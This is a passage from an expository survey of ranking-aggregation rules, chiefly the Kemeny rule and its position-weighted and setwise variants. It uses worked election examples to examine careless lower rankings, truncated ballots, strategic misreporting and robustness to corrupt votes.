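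In *Social Choice for Human Computation*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen ran voting experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Rules with theoretical guarantees under simple error models did significantly better than basic voting rules. So a model can lead to a useful rule even if it describes people's errors imperfectly. But in further experiments, reported in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, they found that human errors can differ from what popular models predict. Elkind and Shah call the Mallows model "somewhat unrealistic" and say it is popular partly because it conveniently controls the noise with a single number.

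Political elections are harder to use as a test because nobody knows the true ranking, if there is one. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) describes how Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann instead built a spatial model to resemble data from actual elections and used it to compare common voting rules. In *Statistical Comparison of Aggregation Rules for Votes* (2007), Truchon and Gordon developed a general method for such comparisons, with figure skating among its subjects.

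A model of honest mistakes also leaves out voters who deliberately submit false rankings. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) considers that the chosen error model may be wrong, and looks for rules that still work when some votes are corrupt.

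## Arbitrary orderings at the bottom of the vote

A voter who ranks ten candidates puts 45 pairs in order. If the voter has thought about three favourites and fills in the other seven places without much care, 21 of those pairs mean very little. With twenty candidates and the same three favourites, 136 of the 190 pairs mean very little. Under the Kemeny rule, each of these pairs counts as much as the voter's choice between first and second place.

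Phung and Hamel (2023), in *Space reduction techniques for the 3-wise Kemeny problem*, object to the Kemeny rule because they think that typical voters attend to a shortlist of favourites and put everyone else in "a rather random order", and that the resulting noise can change the consensus ranking. They present this as a reasonable assumption about voters rather than a measurement.

### Three careless voters out of thirteen

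A small election shows what can happen:

| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 6 | ztxy |
| 4 | tzxy |
| 3 | xytz |

The first ten voters have views about z and t, and prefer z by 6 to 4. The last three care only about x and y, so they rank those two first and then list the others alphabetically, which puts t above z. With their votes, t beats z by 7 to 6. No other pairwise contest is close, and the Kemeny ranking is tzxy, with a total distance of 18, against 19 for ztxy.

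If just one of the three had written z above t, z would have won. If each had tossed a coin to order them, t would have won only if all three coins favoured t, which happens one time in eight.

A judgement that is right half the time has log-odds of zero and should get no weight, but the Kemeny rule gives it full weight. This does less harm when there are many voters, because random orderings mostly cancel. If a million voters order two candidates at random, the margin they produce is typically around 1,000 votes. On average, random orderings at the bottom of the vote leave every margin the same as if those voters had left the places blank. Arbitrary orderings that all favour the same candidates are more harmful because they don't cancel, and voters produce them by copying names in the order printed on the ballot.

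Any remedy is difficult because a ballot doesn't show whether the voter ordered the lowest choices carefully. The three voters may have thought hard about z and wanted to keep it out. In Borda's example with 21 voters, the best reason not to elect a was that 13 of them had ranked a last.

### Eleven million voters

Phung and Hamel give a larger example, in which the candidates are four political parties:

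| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 5 million | ztxy |
| 2 million | ytxz |
| 2 million | txyz |
| 1 million | xyzt |
| 1 million | x, y, then z and t in either order |

The million voters in the last row prefer x, then y, and ignore the other two parties. Their order of z and t affects only one duel:

| Duel | Votes, in millions | Margin, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| t beats x | 9 to 2 | 7 |
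| x beats y | 9 to 2 | 7 |
| t beats y | 7 to 4 | 3 |
| x beats z | 6 to 5 | 1 |
| y beats z | 6 to 5 | 1 |
| z beats t | between 7 to 4 and 6 to 5 | between 3 and 1 |

The majorities form a cycle in which z beats t, t beats x and x beats z. The ranking ztxy contradicts the two narrow majorities against z, whose margins total 2 million. The ranking txyz contradicts only the majority for z over t. If the careless million split evenly, that majority also has a margin of 2 million, and the two rankings tie. If more than half of them write z above t, ztxy is the only Kemeny ranking, but if more than half write t above z, the only one is txyz, and z drops from first place to last.

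So people with no opinion about z and t choose between them. If they all toss coins, the number who put t above z will usually be within about a thousand of half a million, and z and t are equally likely to win. But if 1% of the group copies a ballot that lists t first while the rest toss coins, t's expected lead within the group is 10,000. That is about ten times the typical random variation, so t is almost certain to win. Phung and Hamel point out that t's party could get the same result through persuasion or bribery.

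They regard z as the more convincing winner, which is debatable. Six million of the eleven million voters prefer both x and y to z, and at least four million put z last. Nine million put t first or second. But the result depends on the one group that doesn't care about it, which is hard to defend. Even if that whole group wrote t above z, a majority of all voters would still prefer z to t, yet t would win.

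### How much of this is peculiar to the Kemeny rule

In the election with 13 voters, t is the Condorcet winner, so ranked pairs, the Schulze method and every other rule that satisfies Condorcet's principle elect t. The Borda rule also elects t, by 27 points to 26, and it too would switch to z if one of the three careless voters swapped the last two names. Plurality elects z, with six first places to four. The 3-wise Kemeny rule, a variant that also counts disagreements about who is best in each group of three, elects z too.

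The example is therefore an argument against counting all duels equally, or against asking voters to rank people they know nothing about. It gives little reason to replace the Kemeny rule with another rule based on duels.

The larger example does expose a weakness of the Kemeny rule itself. Ranked pairs keeps the majority for z over t and skips the two narrow majorities against z. Under both ranked pairs and the Schulze method, z wins as long as at least one of the careless million puts z above t. The Kemeny rule instead adds the two narrow defeats together, and their total is close enough to the margin of z over t that careless votes decide the outcome. Clones of a candidate gain influence in the same way, although x and y are not clones here.

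| Rule | 13 voters | 11 million voters |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | t | z or t, depending on the careless million |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | t | z, unless the careless million all favour t |
| Borda | t | t |
| Plurality | z | z |

The Borda rule gives t at least 20 million points in the larger election and z at most 17 million, so the careless voters don't affect the winner there. Neither example shows that one rule is always safer than another. Carelessly ordered rankings at the bottom of a ballot matter when they affect a contest that is close under the rule in use, and which contests are close depends on the rule.

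### How careless are real voters?

Researchers who study choices have long suspected that people rank their lower choices less carefully, and *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice* (Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work. One model it cites, by Jerry Hausman and Paul Ruud, assumes more random variation at each step down the list, on the grounds that people generally report their top choices more carefully. Tiredness could explain this, but people may also apply different criteria to their lower choices.

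Awadelkarim and colleagues' own data favour the second explanation, at least in part. They modelled how families in San Francisco ranked kindergarten programmes, fitting the models to one year's lists and testing them on the next year's. Predictions improved considerably when the model took into account which programmes a family had already listed, and they improved most for the lower places. If families had filled those places at random, their higher choices would not have helped to predict them. But these families could stop whenever they liked, and in the first year they listed about ten of the 154 programmes on average, so people who must rank every option may behave differently.

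*Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) offers a more direct test, based on ballot layout. It reports survey experiments, run before three American elections in 2022, that showed each respondent the candidates in a random order. Random order breaks any link between a candidate and a line on the ballot, so if people rank by preference alone, the patterns they mark on the page should all be equally common. But in the two Alaskan contests, with four candidates each, respondents marked some patterns far more often than others, notably straight down the list.

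Atsusaka also asked the Alaskan respondents about each contest twice. In one contest 31% marked the same pattern both times, and in the other 37% did, although no more than 3% had seen the names in the same order. But a candidate's place in the list rarely helped or hurt that candidate. About 91% of the 264 estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and the rest showed almost no consistent pattern.

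Actual votes showed less of this behaviour. Alaska lists candidates alphabetically in the first of its 40 state house districts and rotates the list by one place in each subsequent district. Atsusaka compared how often voters submitted a given ranking in districts where it matched the printed order and in districts where it did not. The difference suggests that about 0.6% to 3% of ballots in the 2022 Senate race simply followed the list, a habit known as donkey voting. If 3% of all voters did this, the candidate listed higher in a duel would gain a margin of 3% of the vote, which could reverse the result only if it was close.

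These figures probably understate the problem that Phung and Hamel describe. The comparison covers only people who ranked all four candidates, and it detects only ballots that follow the list from first place down. Someone who picks a favourite with care and then copies the other names in order does not count as a donkey voter, even though their lower rankings are arbitrary.

Alaska's rotation of the list also suits plurality better than it suits the Kemeny rule. Over four districts the printed orders are abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, so each name comes first once. But three of the four orders put a above b, three put b above c, three put c above d, and three put d above a. If the districts have equal numbers of donkey voters, those votes form a majority cycle. Printing the names in a new random order for each voter avoids this, because any two candidates are then equally likely to appear in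 either order. Atsusaka warns that even full randomisation may not stop such voting from affecting results. Under the Kemeny rule, it still leaves chance variation in the margins, which matters mainly when duels are close.

Surveys can be much noisier than elections. In *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, Atsusaka and Kim (2025) asked 1,082 American adults to rank a household, a neighbourhood, a city or town, and a state by size. Only 754 got the order right. Allowing for lucky guesses, they estimate that about 32% of the answers were random. This is a reason for caution when applying the Kemeny rule to survey data, but it is a poor guide to elections, because voters have more at stake and the random answers were arbitrary throughout, not just in the lower ranks.

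Some ballots that look like mistakes are deliberate. Bruce Poliquin, a former congressman from Maine, suggested in 2022 that his supporters rank him several times on the same ballot. FairVote's *Voters followed Bruce Poliquin's suggestion for how to rank their ballots* finds that nearly one in four of them did so. A voter who fills in a ballot this way clearly wants to support one candidate and rank nobody else.

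### Voters who stop early

The obvious remedy for careless orderings at the bottom of a ballot is to let voters leave those places blank. If the three voters in the small election write only xy, z beats t by 6 to 4, and the Kemeny ranking is ztxy. In the larger election, if the careless million stop after x and y, z beats t by 6 million to 4 million. That margin of 2 million exactly equals the combined margins of z's two narrow defeats, so the two rankings tie even though the careless orderings are gone.

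*Partially Informed Elections* (2023) cites evidence that people prefer to give partial rankings when they can, but notes that some Australian elections do not count incomplete ballots. Voters in those elections have to rank even the candidates they have no opinion about if they want their ballots to count.

Phung and Hamel interpret a blank as a tie for last place among the unranked candidates. The ballot counts as a vote for each ranked candidate over each unranked one, but not as a vote between two unranked candidates. Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023) make the same choice in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation on Ranked-Choice Electoral Outcomes* and say that election offices do so in practice.

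Under the Borda rule, it matters whether unranked candidates are counted as tied or simply last. An office can give each of them no points, or it can split the points for the empty places among them, which would give z and t half a point each on the ballot xy. The Kemeny rule requires no such choice, because a tie between z and t on one ballot adds the same amount to the score of every strict ranking and so does not affect which ranking wins.

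The other main option is to read a blank as no opinion and count a pair only when the voter has ranked both candidates. This can produce a very different result. Suppose six voters write only a, two write ba and one writes ab:

| Meaning of a blank | Votes for a over b | Votes for b over a |
|---|---|---|
| Tied for last | 7 | 2 |
| No opinion | 1 | 2 |

Under the second reading, the six people who named only their favourite have no influence. That seems wrong for an election where everyone knows the candidates. It makes more sense when a blank reflects ignorance, as when a reviewer has read only some of the applications or a search engine has never indexed a page.

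Atsusaka (2022), in *Causal Inference with Ranking Data*, proposes that researchers take a more cautious approach and treat the unranked places as missing data. A voter who ranked three of ten candidates might have put an unranked one anywhere from fourth to tenth, so each duel has a range of possible results. If the three voters write only xy, the true result between z and t could be anything from a 9–4 win for z to a 7–6 win for t. A duel is safe if the same candidate wins at both ends of the range. This one isn't safe, and the range shows how much depends on the blanks without choosing a winner.

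Ballot limits can also force voters to leave candidates unranked. Minneapolis lets voters rank up to three candidates and New York City up to five, however many are running. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) counts 72 elections in its database with a limit too low for a full ranking, and 110 without such a limit. These limits exclude lower rankings that voters would have considered carefully as well as those they would have filled in carelessly.

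Dickerson and colleagues give an example with 500 voters and four candidates that shows what a limit can do. Some of these voters stopped early by choice. The table compares the duels on their original ballots with those that result from keeping only the first two places, counting unranked candidates as tied for last:

| Duel | Original ballots | First two places only |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a by 124 | a by 71 |
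| a and c | a by 8 | c by 25 |
| a and d | a by 118 | d by 1 |
| b and c | b by 128 | b by 122 |
| b and d | d by 76 | d by 38 |
| c and d | c by 49 | c by 49 |

On the original ballots, a is the Condorcet winner and the Kemeny ranking is adbc. After the cut, a loses two duels and the Kemeny ranking becomes abcd, so a still wins but d falls from second place to last. The cut does change the winner from a to d under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the next remaining candidate on each ballot.

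Such reversals are rare in practice under instant-runoff voting. Dickerson and colleagues applied limits to real votes from 1,171 elections, nearly all political contests in Scotland and the United States, and assumed that voters would not change their top choices in response. A limit of two changed the winner in about 10% of the elections it could affect, and a limit of three in about 3%. These results are weaker evidence about the Kemeny rule, which uses every pair from the start, because instant-runoff voting uses a lower place on a ballot only after eliminating everyone above it.

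Even voters who choose to leave some candidates unranked may not like those candidates least. *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) models voters who see the candidates one at a time, as they might on a website. A voter keeps a candidate only if it is acceptable and better than every candidate shown before it, and then ranks the candidates kept. Suppose a voter's true order is abcd and all four are acceptable. If the website shows c, a, b and d in that order, the voter keeps only c and a, and submits the ballot ac. Counting b as tied for last then records a preference for c over b, although the voter prefers b to c.

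They prove that, with such voters, a rule is immune to the order of presentation if and only if it uses only first choices. The Kemeny rule fails this test, as do the Borda rule and every other rule that uses lower rankings, however it counts blanks. The model is narrow, since people with a printed list can go back and compare. But it shows that complete protection would require ignoring everything below first choices. Plurality does this and passes the test, but in Borda's example it elected a even though 13 voters had put a last.

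## Rules that weight duels by position

Researchers have proposed several rules that count disagreements near the bottom of a vote for less, as a compromise between counting every duel in full and ignoring everything below first place. Like the Kemeny rule, these rules select the ranking closest to the votes, but they measure distance differently.

### Cheaper swaps near the bottom

Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, had web search in mind, where an error among the first few results matters more than one further down. They assign a weight to each step between neighbouring places: δ₂ between first and second, δ₃ between second and third, and so on. A candidate that moves several places between two rankings gets the average weight of the steps it crosses. For each pair that the rankings order differently, the Kendall tau distance adds 1, while the weighted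 distance adds the product of the two candidates' averages.

With δ₂ = 1 and δ₃ = 0.5, consider the rankings abc and bca. Candidate a drops from first place to third, so its average is 0.75. Candidate b crosses only the upper step and gets 1, and c crosses only the lower one and gets 0.5. The rankings disagree on a and b, which adds 0.75 × 1, and on a and c, which adds 0.75 × 0.5. The distance is therefore 1.125, compared with a Kendall tau distance of 2. Swapping only the top two candidates gives a distance of 1. Swapping only the bottom two gives 0.25, because each has an average of 0.5 and the two averages are multiplied.

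Kemeny's axioms rule out swap costs that vary by position. One of the axioms, as Farnoud (2013) lists them, applies when a ranking lies between two others, meaning that it keeps every order on which they agree. Its distances to the other two must then add up to the distance between them. *Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation* (2012) traces the equal cost of all swaps to this axiom, and an example with three candidates shows why. One route from abc to its reverse, cba, goes through bac and bca, and uses two swaps at the top and one at the bottom. Another goes through acb and cab, and uses one at the top and two at the bottom. The axiom makes both routes the same length, so the two kinds of swap must cost the same.

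Giving less weight to swaps at the bottom therefore requires dropping this axiom. *Novel Distance Measures* drops it and defines the distance between two rankings as the smallest total weight of any series of swaps that turns one into the other. This distance still satisfies the triangle inequality, because going through a third ranking can't give a total below that minimum.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii state that their distance satisfies the triangle inequality too, but it doesn't when the costs fall steeply. Their proof converts the costs of places into weights for candidates, and those weights change with the rankings being compared. For example, if δ₂ = 1 and δ₃ = 0.1, the distance from acb to cab is 1, but the distances from acb to abc and from abc to cab are 0.01 and 0.605, which add up to only 0.615.

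This can produce absurd results when the distance is used to combine votes. Suppose six voters submit acb and five submit cab:

| Ranking | Distance to acb | Distance to cab | Total for 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0.01 | 0.605 | 3.085 |
| cba | 0.605 | 0.01 | 3.68 |
| acb | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| cab | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The other two rankings, bac and bca, have even higher totals. The closest ranking is abc, which puts b above c although all eleven voters put c above b. The Kemeny rule never reverses the order of a pair that all voters rank the same way.

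The triangle inequality fails here whenever δ₃ is less than a third of δ₂. Realistic weights can fall that steeply. Kumar and Vassilvitskii suggest, among other options, weighting each swap by the click-through rate it loses. In their data the rate was 48.8% for the first search result, 14.6% for the second and 8.9% for the third. Swapping the first two results then has a weight of 34.2 percentage points, and swapping the next two has a weight of 5.7, a sixth as much. With those weights, abc is again the closest ranking to the eleven votes.

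### Who chooses the costs

A search engine can at least use its users' behavior to choose weights. Besides click-through rates, Kumar and Vassilvitskii tried a discount formula that is standard in evaluating search results, and a cutoff that gives no weight to swaps below fifth place. They tested these on clicks from about 80,000 Yahoo! queries. The weighted Kendall distance correlated more closely with a weighted footrule distance than the unweighted versions did with each other. This agreement is reassuring, but both distances could still use the wrong weights. Kumar and Vassilvitskii acknowledge that there is no suitable ground truth to test against.

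Other researchers fix the costs. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) makes each cost a constant fraction of the one above it, for example 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on.

A hiring committee has no click data, and its seemingly technical choice of costs can decide who gets the job. In the previous section's election with 13 voters, six submitted ztxy, four submitted tzxy, and three who cared only about x and y submitted xytz. If each cost is 90% of the one above, the closest ranking is tzxy, with a total of 15.8 against 16.2 for ztxy. If each cost is half of the one above, the closest is ztxy, with 8.5 against 9.8 for tzxy. The winner changes from t to z when the fraction falls below about 82%, and the votes give no basis for choosing between 80% and 85%. A chair who has seen the ballots could pick the winner by setting the fraction, so the committee would have to agree on it before anyone sees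 them.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii also give candidates weights and multiply each disagreement by the product of the two candidates' weights. They prove that a candidate with weight 6 has the same effect as six clones. Conversely, in the earlier election where six clones of b made a win instead of b, giving each clone a weight of one sixth would restore the original result. But someone then has to decide which candidates are clones of one another, and the rule no longer treats all candidates alike.

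### Groups of three

Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard (2019) object in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* that a rule with m−1 position weights gives the user no obvious way to set them. Their setwise Kemeny rule has a single parameter, k. The k-wise distance between two rankings is the number of groups of at most k candidates in which the two rankings put different members highest. The rule returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to the votes.

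With k = 2 the groups are pairs and this is the Kemeny rule. With k = 3 it is the 3-wise Kemeny rule.

The extra weight at the top comes from the larger groups. Suppose a vote ranks x above y and the proposed consensus ranks y above x. They disagree on the pair, and also on every group of x, y and a candidate w ranked below x in the vote and below y in the consensus, because x ranks first in that group in the vote and y ranks first in the consensus. So with groups of up to three (k = 3), the pair adds 1 plus the number of such candidates w to the total disagreement. In a list of ten, swapping the top two candidates counts as 9 disagreements and swapping the bottom two counts as 1. The count for the top two rises to 37 with groups of up to four, and to 256 with groups of every size.

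One reason to count groups is that some candidates may withdraw after the vote. The post then goes to the remaining candidate ranked highest in the consensus, and a voter is disappointed if they preferred another remaining candidate. Baldiga and Green studied rankings that minimise the expected number of disappointed voters. The 3-wise rule does this when the remaining candidates are equally likely to be any group of two or three. Gilbert and colleagues think the rule makes sense even when nobody withdraws.

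For the 13 voters, it is easier to count agreements than disagreements. Four candidates form six pairs and four groups of three, so a ranking can agree with each vote up to ten times:

| Votes | Agreements with ztxy | Agreements with tzxy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 ztxy | 6 × 10 = 60 | 6 × 7 = 42 |
| 4 tzxy | 4 × 7 = 28 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| 3 xytz | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Total | 91 | 88 |

The 3-wise ranking is ztxy, so z wins, whereas the Kemeny rule elects t. Each of the first ten voters now counts three times in the contest between z and t, once for the pair, once for the group with x and once for the group with y. The three careless voters count only once each, because their favourite in each larger group is x or y. The first ten voters give z a lead of six, which the careless voters reduce to three.

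The rule also settles the election with eleven million voters, where Phung and Hamel show that z wins even if all one million careless voters rank t above z.

### Careless votes can still decide

A careless ordering now counts for less, but it can still decide the winner. Suppose five voters submit ztxy, five submit tzxy and one submits xyzt. The first ten care about z and t, and each gets three votes between them, but they are evenly split and cancel out. The eleventh voter, who filled in the last two places at random, makes z the winner by 87 agreements to 86. Had that voter written xytz, t would have won by the same score.

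The protection also depends on who else is on the list. If four candidates join the 13-voter election and every voter ranks them last in the same order, each newcomer forms one more group of three with z and t, and every voter's favourite in that group is z or t. A careful voter's preference now counts seven times instead of three, and a careless voter's counts five times instead of once. The six voters for z contribute 42. The four careful voters for t contribute 28 and the three careless ones 15, which makes 43, so t wins instead of z.

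Under the Kemeny rule, adding candidates whom everyone ranks last does not change the ranking of the others. Lederer proved that rules which weight duels by the places in each vote lack this property unless all the weights are equal. The setwise rule differs slightly, since its weights also depend on the consensus, but it has the same problem. Gilbert and colleagues show in one of their proofs that any setwise rule with a fixed k gives the Kemeny ranking of the other candidates once enough candidates whom everyone ranks last are added.

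A larger k delays this. With four unwanted candidates and k = 4, z wins again, by 132 to 121, but with ten, t leads again. Unwanted candidates stop mattering only when groups of every size count, because each one then doubles the weight of every disagreement among the others. The top of the vote then has an enormous influence, as the ratio of 256 to 1 for a list of ten suggests.

*On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (2024) extends the idea to a family of distances. These distances compare the top choices in every group of candidates, with weights for the size of the group and the importance of each candidate. The paper characterises the family by axioms and gives approximation algorithms. The family is flexible, but it again requires choosing weights, a problem the setwise rule had reduced to choosing k.

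### Electing a candidate whom most voters put last

The 3-wise rule keeps several good properties of the Kemeny rule. It treats all candidates alike, it is consistent when two groups of voters merge, and it never overrules a unanimous preference. Gilbert and colleagues also prove that moving a winner up in some votes cannot make that candidate lose. Phung and Hamel add that a candidate whom more than half the voters put first always wins.

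The 3-wise ranking is also statistically justified as the most likely true ranking if each additional unit of 3-wise distance from the truth makes a vote less probable by the same factor. In that model, voters make fewer mistakes about the best candidates than about the worst.

But by Young and Levenglick's theorem, any other neutral and consistent rule must violate their Condorcet condition, and the 3-wise rule goes further, since it can reject a Condorcet winner. Gilbert and colleagues use an example from Baldiga and Green:

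| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 49 | abc |
| 48 | cba |
| 3 | bca |

Candidate b beats a by 51 to 49 and c by 52 to 48, but the 3-wise ranking is abc, with 199 agreements out of a possible 400. The Kemeny ranking, bca, has only 157. Gilbert and colleagues consider the 3-wise result defensible because 49 voters put a first and only three put b first.

Fifty-one voters rank candidate a last, and a loses both duels. The rule has therefore elected a Condorcet loser, a candidate whom every rival beats. Borda made a very similar complaint about plurality, which can also elect such a candidate. The win is also narrow, since the ranking cba, which puts a last, has 198 agreements, one fewer than the winning ranking.

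In the same example, the rule also violates reversal symmetry, the principle that if one candidate is the only winner and every voter then reverses their ballot, that candidate should not win again. The reversed votes are 49 for cba, 48 for abc and 3 for acb. Candidate a, who won the original election, now comes first on 51 of the 100 ballots and wins again. Phung and Hamel, who proved with an election of their own that the rule fails both principles, call them "minor drawbacks". These failures seem more serious than that for a rule meant to pick a winner.

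One might hope that the rule rejects a Condorcet winner only when the duels are close, but Phung and Hamel found an election with 43 voters and nine candidates in which they are not. Call two of the candidates p and q:

| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 15 | p, q, then the other seven |
| 13 | q, p, then the other seven |
| 15 | the other seven in reverse order, then q, p |

Candidate q wins every duel by 28 to 15, or 65% of the votes, yet p wins the election. The first 15 voters each count eight times for p over q, once for the pair and once for each group with one of the other seven candidates, which gives p 120. The next 13 voters prefer q to p and also count eight times each, which gives q 104. The last 15 voters also prefer q to p but count only once each, which brings q to 119.

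Those 15 voters may have ordered their last two places carelessly, or they may just as well have put p last because they thought p would be a disaster. The rule gives them the same small weight in both cases.

Phung and Hamel enlarge this kind of election to bring the rejected candidate's share in every duel as close to two thirds as they like. They also prove that a candidate with at least three quarters of the votes in every duel always wins. Suppose x has that much support and some y stands immediately above x in the consensus. Swapping them improves the agreement on that pair. For any w further down, at least half the voters prefer x to both y and w, because the two majorities for x must overlap by at least that much. The swap therefore doesn't reduce agreement on the larger groups, and repeating such swaps moves x to first place. Phung and Hamel leave open the exact share at which a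 win becomes certain, which lies somewhere between two thirds and three quarters.

### Computing the setwise ranking

Weighting by position does not make the computation easier. Gilbert and colleagues proved that finding the ranking is NP-hard for every fixed k of at least three, even with four votes. Their proof turns an ordinary Kemeny problem into a setwise one by adding unwanted candidates at the bottom, which leaves the number of voters unchanged. Peters's later hardness result for three votes therefore carries over to the setwise rule. The proof does not cover the version that counts groups of every size, because k then grows with the number of candidates.

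Several shortcuts that speed up the Kemeny rule no longer work. For instance, Phung and Hamel show that the three-quarters majority rule still holds for up to five candidates but can fail with six or more. They developed replacements that use groups of three and four candidates.

For short lists, the difference in running time is small. Gilbert and colleagues' program took about 71 seconds on average to handle 18 candidates with k = 2 and about 75 seconds with k = 18.

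In their experiments, larger groups also made ties rarer. With 50 random votes on 18 candidates, an average of 19.7 rankings tied for first under the Kemeny rule, compared with 4.1 for k = 9 and 1.5 for k = 18. Larger groups make the distance finer, so fewer rankings tie. This helps a committee that would otherwise draw lots, although random votes produce more ties than votes from people who broadly agree.

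Phung and Hamel applied both rules to 266 ballots from the British Labour Party's 2010 leadership election, which had five candidates. Both gave the same ranking, with David Miliband first.

### The claim about manipulation

Phung and Hamel also argue that the 3-wise rule is more resistant than the Kemeny rule to manipulation by groups of voters, because it takes a larger majority to be sure of a result. With ten candidates, their theorem for the 3-wise rule guarantees that x ranks above y only if more than 98.6% of voters prefer x, compared with 90% under the Kemeny rule. Anyone trying to force a result would therefore have to persuade or bribe more voters to be certain of success.

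This protection is weaker than it sounds, because a manipulator seldom needs certainty, and a few votes can change the result of a close election under either rule. The higher threshold also makes it harder for an honest majority to get x ranked above y, and by this measure a rule that ignored the votes would count as the most resistant.

Their worked example, the election with eleven million voters, shows that the 3-wise rule can be safer in one election. Another election from the same pair of papers points the other way:

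| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 5 | ztxy |
| 2 | ytxz |
| 2 | xytz |
| 2 | txyz |

Candidate t is the Condorcet winner and wins under the Kemeny rule. Candidate z wins under the 3-wise rule, although six of the eleven voters put z last. The ranking ztxy has 62 agreements, and the next best, txyz, has 60.

The two voters out of eleven who submitted ytxz now have a reason to misreport. Their favourite, y, has no chance, but they prefer t to z. If both submit txyz instead, txyz rises to 70 agreements and ztxy only to 68, so t wins. Under the Kemeny rule, t would have won without any misreporting.

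Adding weak candidates can also change the winner. Phung and Hamel describe adding many of them, which they call dilution, as a way to make one of their theorems apply. In the 13-voter election, t's supporters could make t win by nominating four people whom everybody would rank last.

Determining which rule is safer overall would require counting how often voters could gain by misreporting their preferences under each rule, across many real or simulated elections rather than single ones. Phung and Hamel's simulations instead measure how many pairs of candidates their theorems can put in order before a full search begins. The theorems establish when a majority is large enough to guarantee the result it wants, but not how often a smaller group could gain by casting false ballots.

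## How far a minority of votes can move the ranking

If more than half the voters submit the same ranking, the Kemeny rule returns it, whatever the other votes are. That ranking agrees with the majority in every pairwise comparison, while any other ranking contradicts the majority in at least one.

If 51 members of a committee of 100 submit the same list, the Kemeny rule chooses that list whatever the other 49 submit. This protects the committee if the 49 took bribes, but it leaves almost half the members with no influence if they hold a considered view that the 51 don't share.

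### When the honest voters mostly agree

The protection can hold even when votes differ. If 70% of voters put x above y, an attacker has to replace 20% of all votes to tie the two. In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) say the extended Condorcet criterion makes the rule robust against hostile votes. For example, in a metasearch engine, spam pages that fool a few search engines stay below the legitimate pages as long as each legitimate page still beats each spam page in a majority of the engines.

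Corrupt votes can all shift the ranking in the same direction, so it helps to know the most they can move it. Suppose there are h honest votes and t corrupt ones, with t smaller than h. Let r be the Kemeny ranking of the honest votes alone, s the Kemeny ranking of all the votes, and d the distance between them. Write D(r) and D(s) for the total distances of r and s from the honest votes.

Moving from r to s can bring each corrupt vote closer by at most d. If the honest total rose by more than t × d, then s would not be a Kemeny ranking, so D(s) ≤ D(r) + t × d. By the triangle inequality, each honest vote's distances to r and s add up to at least d, so h × d ≤ D(r) + D(s). Together these give

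d ≤ 2 × D(r) / (h − t).

Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025), in *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces*, prove this for medians under any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. In their example, four voters rank five candidates, and each vote is one swap away from abcde. The total distance from these votes to abcde, D(r), is 4, so adding the reverse vote edcba can move the median by at most 8/3, or two whole pairs. The median doesn't actually move, because the closest pairwise contests still end 3 to 2. The limit depends on how much the honest voters disagree with each other and on the number of corrupt votes, but not on how extreme those votes are.

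### The breakdown function

Statisticians usually measure such resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupt data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Nienkötter and colleagues show that it is at least one half for any median of this kind. But the distance between two rankings has a maximum, so nothing can move a ranking arbitrarily far. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, therefore use a breakdown function, which gives the smallest change in the distribution of votes that moves the result by at least a given distance δ.

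They prove a lower and an upper bound for the Kemeny ranking. Let r now be the Kemeny ranking before the attack, let D be the total distance from all the original votes, and write d(s,t) for the distance between rankings s and t. To make s win, an attacker has to close the gap D(s) − D(t) for every other ranking t. Replacing one vote closes that gap by at most 2 × d(s,t), which happens when the old vote was t and the new one is s. So the number of votes to replace is at least

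the largest value of (D(s) − D(t)) / (2 × d(s,t)) over all other rankings t.

The lower bound is the smallest such number for any s at distance δ or more from r. For the upper bound, they consider one particular attack, which replaces copies of r with its reverse. Each replacement closes the gap between s and t by 2 × (d(r,s) − d(r,t)), and s only has to overtake the rankings t that are closer to r than δ. This bound holds only if enough voters submitted r in the first place. (In their proofs each replaced vote counts twice, once for the vote removed and once for the vote added, so their formulas lack the factor of 2.)

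The familiar nine votes (2 abc, 4 bca and 3 cab) show how uneven the function can be. The Kemeny ranking is bca:

| Pairs to reverse | Votes to replace | Example | New Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 1 | one bca becomes acb | cab |
| at least 2 | 1 | one bca becomes acb | cab |
| all 3 | 3 | three bca become acb | acb |

One voter in nine can change the winner and reverse two of the three pairs. Reversing the whole ranking takes three votes, because acb must end up with a smaller total distance than cab. Their total distances start at 17 and 12, and since the two rankings differ on only one pair, each replaced vote closes that gap of 5 by at most 2.

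Goibert and colleagues compare three kinds of electorate. In one, nearly all votes are the same ranking, and only a large attack moves the result, as the theorem about identical majorities implies. In another, the votes are spread almost evenly over all possible rankings, and a tiny change can reverse the result. For instance, if 1,000 voters submit each of the 24 rankings of four candidates, every duel is tied, so one further vote decides the whole ranking, and reversing that vote reverses the result.

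In the third kind, almost all votes are one of two rankings that differ by a single swap. If 51 voters submit abcd and 49 submit abdc, replacing two votes puts d above c, but changing fewer than 50 votes cannot reorder any other pair. Goibert and colleagues compare this to fake reviews on a shopping site, where a seller can easily rise above close competitors. Real electorates can be fragile in more than one way at once. In one of Goibert and colleagues' examples with four candidates, changing the distribution of votes by less than 5% reverses more than half the pairs.

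### Allowing ties in the result

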